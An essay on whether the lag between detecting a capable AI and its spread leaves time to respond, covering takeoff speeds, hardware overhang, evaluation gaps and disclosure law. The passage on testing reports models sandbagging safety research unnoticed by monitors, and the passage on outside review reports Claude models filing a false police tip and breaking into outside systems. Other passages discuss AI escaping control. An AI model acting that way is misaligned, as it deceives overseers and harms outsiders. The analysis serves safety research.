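# Whether the Time Between Detecting a Capable AI and Its Widespread Use Allows Warning and Response

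## What is the argument that early detection leaves time to respond?

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems through training, a long and expensive process in which many computers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well. Some people who have thought about the dangers of such systems find the cost reassuring. They argue that if only a few organisations can build the most capable AI, somebody should notice a dangerous ability while few organisations have it, and everyone else should have time to prepare before it becomes widespread. This argument could be right that detection comes before widespread use but wrong that the time between them is long enough to prepare.

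A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Inference means running a trained model, and compute means the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, or the hardware that supplies it. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Their developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has no practical way to recall it.

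The word "spread" covers three things that need not happen together. Access is who can use an ability, adoption is how many organisations use it, and copies are the instances of the model running at a given moment. A company can give millions of people access in an afternoon by opening a website, while hospitals and ministries take years to adopt the ability. A developer could also run a very large number of copies for its own purposes without giving outsiders access.

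### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument needs all of the following.

1. **Few places.** A capable AI first exists in a small number of places, because few organisations can afford to train it.
2. **Notice.** Somebody able to act recognises the ability while it is still there.
3. **Delay.** Hardware and networks hold back its spread, since each copy needs suitable computers and the weights have to get to them.
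4. **Response.** Whatever people need to do (repair software, pass a law, switch something off) takes less time than the delay provides.
5. **No shortcut.** The AI does not shorten the delay itself, for instance by finding ways to run on cheaper machines or by getting hold of more of them.

The "few places" premise is mostly about training, while the "delay" premise is mostly about inference, and the two are easy to confuse. Training a model may take an enormous cluster of computers for months. When training ends, the cluster's owner can use it to run many copies of the model. This is usually called a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computers already exist to run many copies of a new AI as soon as it is trained. So the expense that keeps a model in one place at first does not guarantee that there will be few copies of it there.

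The five premises also tend to fail together, because they mostly depend on the price of the hardware. An AI that runs on cheap hardware can start out in more places, which makes it harder to spot, and then has less to slow it down. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true would give the whole argument about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), but that calculation treats the premises as independent.

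### The inequality

Three durations decide whether the argument works in a given case. The spread lag, L, is the time from when an ability first exists to when it is widespread, in whichever of the three senses matters. The detection delay, D, is the time from when it first exists to when somebody able to act recognises it. The response time, R, is how long the response takes. The usable interval is what remains of the lag after detection, and it has to be longer than the response:

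L − D > R

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the related term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier ability is foreseen or shown and when it becomes widely available.

Suppose a company finishes training a model that can break into the control software of older water-treatment plants. The company's testers discover this after one month and tell the government. The model's weights stay private, and running it requires servers that only four or five companies own. Fourteen months after training ends, a rival releases an open-weight model that has the same ability and runs on ordinary machines. The plants need eight months to replace the software. The lag in access is fourteen months and the detection delay is one, which leaves thirteen months to replace the software, so the inequality holds by five months.

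Now suppose that the testers never think of trying water plants, and an outside researcher stumbles on the ability six months after training ends. The open-weight rival arrives at month ten, which leaves the plants four months for a repair that takes eight. Anyone who compared only the ten-month lag with the eight-month repair would have called the situation safe, because that comparison leaves out the six months before detection.

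Even in the comfortable version, the warning could come too late if the worry is about copies. The company could use its training cluster to run a hundred thousand instances within a week of finishing training, three weeks before the testers report. The usable interval is therefore still thirteen months for access but negative for copies. Which figure matters depends on whether the danger is outsiders misusing a tool or a large number of instances doing something unwelcome inside the company's own data centre.

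The officials in these examples also don't know how long the lag will be until it ends. When the testers report, the government knows the detection delay and can estimate the repair time from experience with contractors, but it has to guess the date of the rival's release. If it plans for fourteen months and the release comes after ten, it won't discover the error until month ten.

### Richard Carrier on infrastructure

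Richard Carrier, an American historian and philosopher, gave an early and unusually explicit version of the argument. He was answering questions about AI risk that Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, had emailed to researchers and writers. The interview series ran from 2011 to 2013, and Carrier's answers probably date from 2011 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*).

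Carrier thought it close to inevitable that some AI would turn out to have more power than its makers believed they had given it. He expected deaths, as with the Titanic or the hijacked jets of 2001, followed by a fairly quick recovery. But he thought it very improbable that an AI would have so much power that people could not take it away again. Such a system would depend on a power grid, on physical servers that people can take an axe to, and on an internet that people can shut down by hand. To escape this dependence, it would have to build its own infrastructure, which takes a great deal of time and effort, and the attempt would be "too obvious and thus too easily stopped". Carrier expected humans to be merging with machines anyway by the time an AI could have its own factories, power supplies and a worldwide population of robots.

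Of the five premises, this argument relies on notice, delay and the absence of a shortcut, and it also assumes a very short response time, since an axe works quickly. Notice is the weak premise, because Carrier expected people to notice an attempt to break free, which would happen late. He was much less confident that they would notice the ability itself arriving. Asked for a milestone that would show human-level AI to be five years off, he replied that there would probably be none, that it would come gradually and unexpectedly, and that people would argue about when or whether it had happened. If so, the detection delay could be long, and much of the lag might have passed by the time the "obvious" moment came.

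He put the probability of an AI that people could not disempower at less than 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Readers on LessWrong rightly called figures this small wildly overconfident. An argument from power grids and servers might justify calling such an AI unlikely, but it cannot justify a probability this low, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far larger than 10⁻²⁰.

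Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. Carrier answered that it depended on when the process started. If it began "tomorrow", people would have to manufacture new circuits, build extensions to the machine, supply them with power and debug the result, all at the pace of the existing economy. In that case, Carrier put the probability of superhuman intelligence within days at close to zero. The estimate rose to 33% or more within five years (provided that someone was paying for the project), 67% or more within ten years, and 90% or more within twenty-five years.

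Carrier then conceded that the delay could be much shorter with later technology, which matters more than any of these numbers. He considered human-level AI first arriving fifty years later, when fairly cheap automation in a single room could do all of that work and the new system would draw no more power than the room normally gets. He put the probability of "days" at 90% or more in that case, and gave the same probability to "hours" with the technology of the year 2500. Moving the same AI's arrival back fifty years shortens the delay from years to days because the hardware around it is better.

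These estimates are of how fast an AI would improve, not how fast it would spread. But in Carrier's account the same things limit both, so the concession applies to spread too. It is hard to see why an AI that can redesign and rebuild itself in one room would still need years of conspicuous construction before it could do without its makers, although it would need electricity, which somebody could still cut off.

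Carrier proposed a correspondingly modest response, which was to limit an AI's power when it is first created and work out afterwards how to make it safe. For Siri, Apple's then-new voice assistant, he thought one expert with real authority over safeguards would be enough, at no more than $250,000 a year. Such a safeguard is already in place when the ability appears, so responding takes almost no time. But this requires every company that might need such an expert to have one, and Carrier suspected that developers were not taking the matter seriously.

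### William Hertling's twenty years

In February 2014 two science fiction writers disagreed publicly about how near the "singularity" was (loosely, the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding). In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argued that very little work on strong AI was under way because there was little incentive to build it, and that even a successful system would be unlikely to advance rapidly. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed that no AI would leap beyond human intellect within days or weeks, but argued that this was less comforting than it sounded.

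Hertling ruled out the leap by calculating how long an AI would take to improve itself on limited hardware. In the example, the first human-level AI occupies 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, one hour of assessment and one hour of checks that nothing else has broken, so one round of improvements takes 12,000 hours, or 500 days. The AI can't test many ideas at once because there is no second set of 10,000 computers.

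But computers get cheaper. Hertling took the popular form of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months, and concluded that the AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and a single one after twenty. The figures check. Ten years contain 120 months, which is 6.7 doublings, and two to the power of 6.7 is about 102, so 10,000 machines become 98. Twenty years contain 13.3 doublings, a factor of about 10,300, and the requirement drops to just under one machine. In general, an AI that starts on N computers fits on one after the doubling time multiplied by log₂N, and log₂ of 10,000 is 13.3. The answer therefore moves in direct proportion to the doubling time:

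| Doubling time | Computers needed after 10 years | After 20 years | Years until one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | a hundredth of one | 13 |
| 18 months (Hertling) | 98 | 1 | 20 |
| 24 months | 313 | 10 | 27 |

The calculation includes only improvements in hardware. If programmers also find ways to get the same performance from less computation, the time in every row gets shorter. The times also fall as the starting number of computers falls, but only slowly. An AI that began on 100 computers would still need ten years at Hertling's rate.

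Hertling illustrated what follows with chess. Since about 2005, programs on ordinary commercial hardware have been able to beat the strongest human players. Hertling guessed that there are some hundreds or a few thousand very strong human players, while millions or hundreds of millions of computers can run the best program, so machines have far more total chess-playing capacity than people. In this account, general intelligence would follow the same path, from one AI at the start to a whole civilisation of them within twenty years, running faster than human thought and with motives unlike ours. Alternatively, a single AI could occupy 10,000 of the newer computers and run up to 10,000 times faster.

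Hertling therefore saw the twenty-year interval as a reason to worry, even though it looks generous. He accepted that a capable AI would begin in few places and that hardware would delay its copies. He gave a figure for that lag, but not for how soon people would recognise the problem or how long they would need to deal with it. He argued that reassuring essays make both take longer, because a society that believes the danger is remote is less likely to examine progress in AI or take steps to reduce the risk.

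Hertling did not note that the hardware progress that lets the AI spread would also let it improve faster. If the AI needs only 100 of the computers on sale after ten years, an owner who replaces the original 10,000 machines with new ones can run a hundred copies. If the work divides cleanly among them, the 500-day round of improvements takes five days. After twenty years and another replacement, it takes half a day. In this scenario, the delay before the AI spreads and the obstacle to its rapid improvement are not separate protections, because better hardware weakens both at the same time.

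### Nick Bostrom's three speeds

Carrier and Hertling said a lot about delay but little about response. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what people could do in the time that different scenarios would leave them. His central concept is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Takeoff begins when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has today's books, computers and other aids. It ends when AI reaches a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of humanity.

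A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives political processes time to work. People can try one approach, watch it fail and try another, train new experts, organise campaigns, and negotiate treaties along with the means of enforcing them. If the world turns out to need a new kind of secure infrastructure, or surveillance of AI researchers, there is time to develop it and put it in place. Bostrom expected most preparations made before a slow takeoff to become obsolete, because better ones would become apparent during it.

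A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but they have little time to analyse the situation and too little to build new political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols, so they have to use existing ones. Bostrom expected turbulence as groups competed for advantage. He thought this might hinder a well-organised response or allow radical measures that would not be possible in calmer times.

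A fast takeoff is over in minutes, hours or days, and the outcome may be settled before anyone notices anything unusual. At the slower end of that range, there may be time for a simple, pre-planned act, which Bostrom compared to opening the nuclear briefcase. Otherwise, the outcome depends on "preparations previously put in place".

The three cases show that the time needed to respond depends partly on how much people have prepared beforehand. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is useless in a moderate takeoff if diplomats begin on the first day, but it may be very useful if it is already in force. This makes the "response" premise easier to satisfy than it looks, but the preparation has to happen before anyone has detected a capable AI, so detection cannot be what prompts it.

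Bostrom did not assume that a project would be detected, either. News would get out during a slow takeoff, but during a moderate one a small group of insiders might keep it secret, as in a covert military programme. Commercial projects and small academic teams might also be secretive. If intelligence agencies regarded the prospect as a national security priority, they would probably have the most promising private projects under surveillance, and the host state could nationalise them or shut them down. Such surveillance would alert a government able to act, but it would not in itself warn the public. Bostrom also doubted that there would be a clear signal beforehand. Someone trying to copy a human brain in software would pass an unmistakable milestone, a working insect brain, from which to judge the remaining distance. AI research may have no such milestone, and the field could seem to have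 no clear path until shortly before it succeeded.

Takeoff differs from spread lag because it can happen entirely inside one project, without any outsider having access. In that case, the time to respond ends when the AI becomes too capable to stop. A faster takeoff also makes the same number of months less useful for responding. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes fast takeoff as growth in which the doubling time shrinks from a year to a month, then to a week and then to a day. Over the thirteen months of the water-plant example, an AI's ability would about double if the doubling time were a year, but would grow about 8,000-fold if it were a month. A repair designed for the AI of the first month would then have to work against the far more capable AI of the last month.

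The most disputed part of Bostrom's book was how fast a takeoff to expect. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, though he granted that nothing like a fast or moderate one had ever happened, since the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took from decades to millennia. In his formula, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. He expected effort to rise and resistance to be low around the human level, partly because a project could buy more hardware. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found the possibility worth serious attention and the question far from settled. Brundage cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to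 get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace did not think Bostrom's argument held. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace (2014) used renewable energy to test whether extra money speeds up a technology, and found that measures of progress followed a surprisingly straight line through a steep rise in funding around 1980. One technology is weak evidence, but Bostrom's formula contains no numbers, and he himself called it merely qualitative.

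### Whether more time means more response

All of this assumes that people use the time they get. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then writing for the Global Priorities Project, gave the main reasons for thinking that people would. They argued that researchers who do safety work long in advance don't know what form the AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers can see what they are dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change or beyond, and the total amount of work might grow a hundredfold or more.

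However, gradual progress may draw less attention to the danger. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a slow takeoff lets people experiment with weaker AIs before dangerous ones exist. But it offers the guess, based on what it calls very limited examples, that a single project with a clear and dramatic risk is more likely to be halted than a series of small advances, each of which researchers may make without reconsidering the danger. If so, a longer lag also delays detection, and the time available to respond grows by less than the lag does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that rapid AI progress would force decisions on a much shorter timescale than human institutions were designed for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem right that time helps on the whole, but their hundredfold increase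 is a conjecture about how societies react to a danger they can see coming, and their own comparison with climate change could support a more pessimistic forecast.

### Which ingredient arrives last

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made Carrier's argument against Bostrom in December 2018, calling it the infrastructure problem. To gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, an AI would need vast computing resources, energy, maintenance, raw materials and factories, and probably lawyers to obtain the permits. The essay estimates that building all this would take many years or even decades. Better technology could speed up the work, but someone would first have to build the new machines. One reader objected that an AI might start with a tiny quantity of self-replicating machinery and let it double, so that the size of the first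 step would hardly matter. That objection depends on a technology that nobody has, and the essay answers such proposals by arguing that the delay lies in building the first laboratory.

The essay also rejects the idea of a hardware overhang. Any promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could get, because they would be foolish to leave machines idle during years of work on something so valuable. A commenter on Grace's summary made much the same point, that spare hardware provides a one-off gain, which developers have probably used up by the time their AI reaches human level.

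This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that grows a thousandfold overnight by buying computers, but it gives less support to the argument from early detection. Developers who train a model on every machine they can get will still have those machines when training ends, and running one copy may need only a small fraction of them. How quickly copies can multiply depends on whether the computing power or the method arrives last. If researchers know the method and are waiting for enough computing power, even running the first system will strain the largest cluster in existence, and copies will multiply only as fast as factories make chips. Hertling pictured this case, as did Carrier for an AI built in 2011. If computers are plentiful and the missing piece is an idea, data centres will already have the hardware for a great many copies when someone has that idea. Bostrom took this possibility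 seriously, and Carrier's fifty-years-on scenario is a version of it. Hertling's estimate of twenty years and Carrier's of five or ten were for particular machines at particular prices, and neither man claimed that they would hold for others.

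## Would a capable AI be noticed before it spread?

A long delay before a capable AI spreads is useful only to people who know that the AI exists. Noticing it sounds like a single event, but it takes four steps. The ability exists, tests bring it out, people outside the developer learn of it, and those who can act believe it. The detection delay therefore consists of three waits:

D = testing delay + disclosure delay + belief delay

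In the first water-plant example, all three steps together took a month. A single slow step would have used up the interval. For example, quick testing would not help the plants if the company then withheld the result for a year.

### When an ability begins to exist

The starting date is often unclear, because a model's abilities change during training and can keep changing afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried two checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the later checkpoint completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before. Anyone relying on the earlier tests would have concluded that AI could not yet complete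 that attack.

A model can also gain abilities without any change to its weights if somebody improves its scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools and divide up a task. In late 2024, the best scaffolds written by outsiders raised the average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model that looked harmless at release may therefore become dangerous months later, when somebody writes a better scaffold.

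Test results go out of date for this reason and because newer models arrive. RAND, an American research organisation, gave volunteers eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and most still failed the harder hacking exercises. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that people with no expertise could now solve all of these exercises with AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own.

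### What a test can miss

Much of the evidence on hacking ability comes from a measure called the time horizon. Testers collect tasks, work out how long each takes a human expert, and record which ones a model solves. The time horizon is usually the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), the nonprofit that developed the method, warns that the figure describes how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone.

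Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied the method to hacking, using 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. With a limit of two million tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, its horizon was 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

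The model was the same in both tests, but a difficult attack uses many tokens because the model has to read a lot of code and try new approaches when others fail. If the budget runs out partway through, the tester records a failure, even if the model would eventually have succeeded. The score measures what the model can do for a certain amount of money, and a determined attacker may be willing to spend more than the tester did.

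Lyptus found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 hours to 10.5 (1.76 doublings) takes about ten months. A tester who never raised the budget could therefore recognise the longer horizon ten months late. In the first water-plant example, that would leave four months of the fourteen-month lag for a repair that takes eight.

Testers sometimes knowingly accept this error. AISI caps its standard hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. If AISI removed the cap from the standard tasks, the newest models would solve too many of them for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six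 of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest takes an expert twelve hours, so the test cannot show how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

Tests can also overstate an ability. AISI's simulated networks, for example, lack the defenders that real networks often have. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The security firm Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model did well on individual tasks but completed none of the longer attack scenarios.

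OpenAI's decision still seems sensible, because acting on an uncertain result cuts the testing delay to almost nothing, though it causes some false alarms. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help ordinary people to make biological weapons. *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) described this as an early warning system being triggered. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities, also doubted that Anthropic had tested the model to its full limits, which would mean the model was more capable than the tests showed.

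All of these problems arise even when a model is doing its best, and testers can't assume that it is. AISI found that models could sometimes strategically underperform when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of any model trying to do so unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

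### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

If progress were regular enough, officials could prepare for an ability before any test detected it. Progress in hacking has not been that regular. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

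*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, measured how far the AI models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. It combined about fifteen sets of test results into a single index, which mostly reflects skill at exploiting software flaws, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

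Anthropic recognised the model's hacking ability before general release, and at first gave the model only to selected organisations to let them secure their software. Someone able to act therefore noticed while few people had the model. But an official who planned from the trend line would have expected hacking ability at this level in about November 2026. It arrived in April, which left seven months less to prepare.

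Some observers then doubted that there was much to prepare for, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos Preview and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to the tests. Some comparisons had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability could change the results only slightly. Newer, harder tests showed a clearer difference. Epoch AI published this analysis on 11 June, about two months after Mythos Preview was introduced.

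It was less certain whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws rose steeply at 21 large organisations that spring, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. If earlier models were nearly as good, part of this ability had existed for some time before anybody spent enough money to see it.

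### What people outside the developer learn

A company can use a model internally for as long as it likes before announcing it. Adler noted a rumour that OpenAI had something like o1, its first "reasoning" model, for some months before releasing it. He added that another company might already have a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 and be using it in secret, perhaps with little monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Such secrecy matters most when the danger comes from the number of copies of a model.

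Outside reviewers can shorten this wait, but they depend on what the company lets them see and publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

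METR described its review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it did neither. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's access has improved since then. Kanehiro Akinai's October 2026 report for a Japanese news site says Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and could not veto publication of their risk analysis. But the public may learn little more than before. METR used extensive private data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic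 then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check most of the reasons for them.

Arrangements of this kind don't help when the developer itself has not noticed. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) examines this and other cases in which the company's models took actions on real websites that they should not have.

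In July, an Anthropic AI model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam, and it read like a message from a member of the public. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable.

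The tip did little harm and required no remarkable ability, so the case is weak evidence about how quickly Anthropic would notice something dangerous. A company presumably looks harder for signs of a weapon than for stray web forms. But serious events have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one of the 2026 cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. It dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

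### What the law makes developers disclose

A natural reply is that frontier training is too expensive to hide easily, and that a government can require the few companies doing it to report on their work. Safety testing in the United States was voluntary when Adler was writing in May 2025, but that has partly changed.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ calculations in training, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

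California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

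So the reply is stronger than it was, though more so about the existence of large models than about what they can do. The European notice depends on the amount of computation, so officials learn that a powerful model is coming but not that it can break into a water plant. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so whether it covers internal use is arguable. California does cover internal use, but an ability that appears just after one summary could go unreported for three months, until the next one, and the summaries go to officials, not the public. The Philadelphia tip would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, since the definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

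A law that requires a company to publish and follow its own plan gives outsiders little information if the plan commits the company to little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

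### Whether anyone believes the warning

The people who can act may see the test results and still do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we should expect this. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

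Yudkowsky argued that people look at one another to decide whether they are in an emergency, see calm faces, and stay calm themselves. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But everybody hears an alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky thought that no agreed signal would warn people that general AI was close. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, only two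 answered. He argued that if experts can't agree beforehand on what would alarm them, people will respond to each new result by waiting for a consensus that does not arrive in time.

The events of 2026 are a partial test. Many people publicly changed their minds before AI had surpassed people at everything. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a wave of incidents and faster progress had convinced a number of researchers and company leaders that the danger of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was the speed of progress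 in mathematics. Yudkowsky had expected people who said such things to keep looking foolish or frightened, which now seems too pessimistic, at least about the AI industry.

But people did not respond as they would to an alarm. Some took the incidents as their warning, while Patel was persuaded two months later, largely by mathematics. Others were persuaded by neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risks. This fits Yudkowsky's account. One reason for the disagreement, according to Cotra, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and training may simply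 have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

Podcasters and researchers are also not the people with the most power to act. In September President Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, who signed an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". Officials were evidently paying attention, but such an agreement leaves the decisions with the developers.

If no warning will come on its own, governments and companies could try to create one by deciding in advance which result should make them act. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Deciding in advance avoids some of the argument later. It works better for narrow abilities such as hacking than for general intelligence, which is harder to define.

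People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research, which it had revised since its previous risk report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this judgement sixteen weeks later, on 5 November.

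## How much hardware does a capable AI need in order to spread?

The argument from early detection relies mostly on hardware limits to slow an AI's spread after somebody notices it. How long they can do so depends on what fraction of the training cluster one copy needs to run.

### From one training run to a million copies

Writing one token takes a model roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses. Learning from one token takes only about three times as many, because the computers also have to work out how to adjust every weight. Training needs a lot of hardware because a frontier model learns from many trillions of tokens and its developer wants to finish within months. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call training the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, and note that many copies can run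 once the model is in use.

Suppose a developer trains a model over 100 days using 10²⁷ operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The developer's machines then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Suppose also that the finished model uses a trillion weights for each token, with two operations per weight, and that each copy writes 50 tokens per second. Each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the developer could run about 1.2 million copies on the machines it already has.

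The number of copies that the training cluster can run is C ÷ (T × c), where C is the computation used in training, T is the length of training in seconds and c is the computation one copy needs per second. If nearly all of the training consists of learning from text, the size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs more computation per copy but also needs a larger cluster to train in the same time. The number of copies is then three times the number of tokens learned from, divided by T and by the number of tokens each copy writes per second. A developer that spread the same training over 200 days instead of 100, on half as many machines, could run only half as many copies at the end.

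Clusters of this size exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the example needs about 290,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that one data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion.

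The owner of such a cluster has little reason to switch it off when training ends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Leaving it idle for a year would therefore save at most 2.4% of its construction cost.

### What the calculation leaves out

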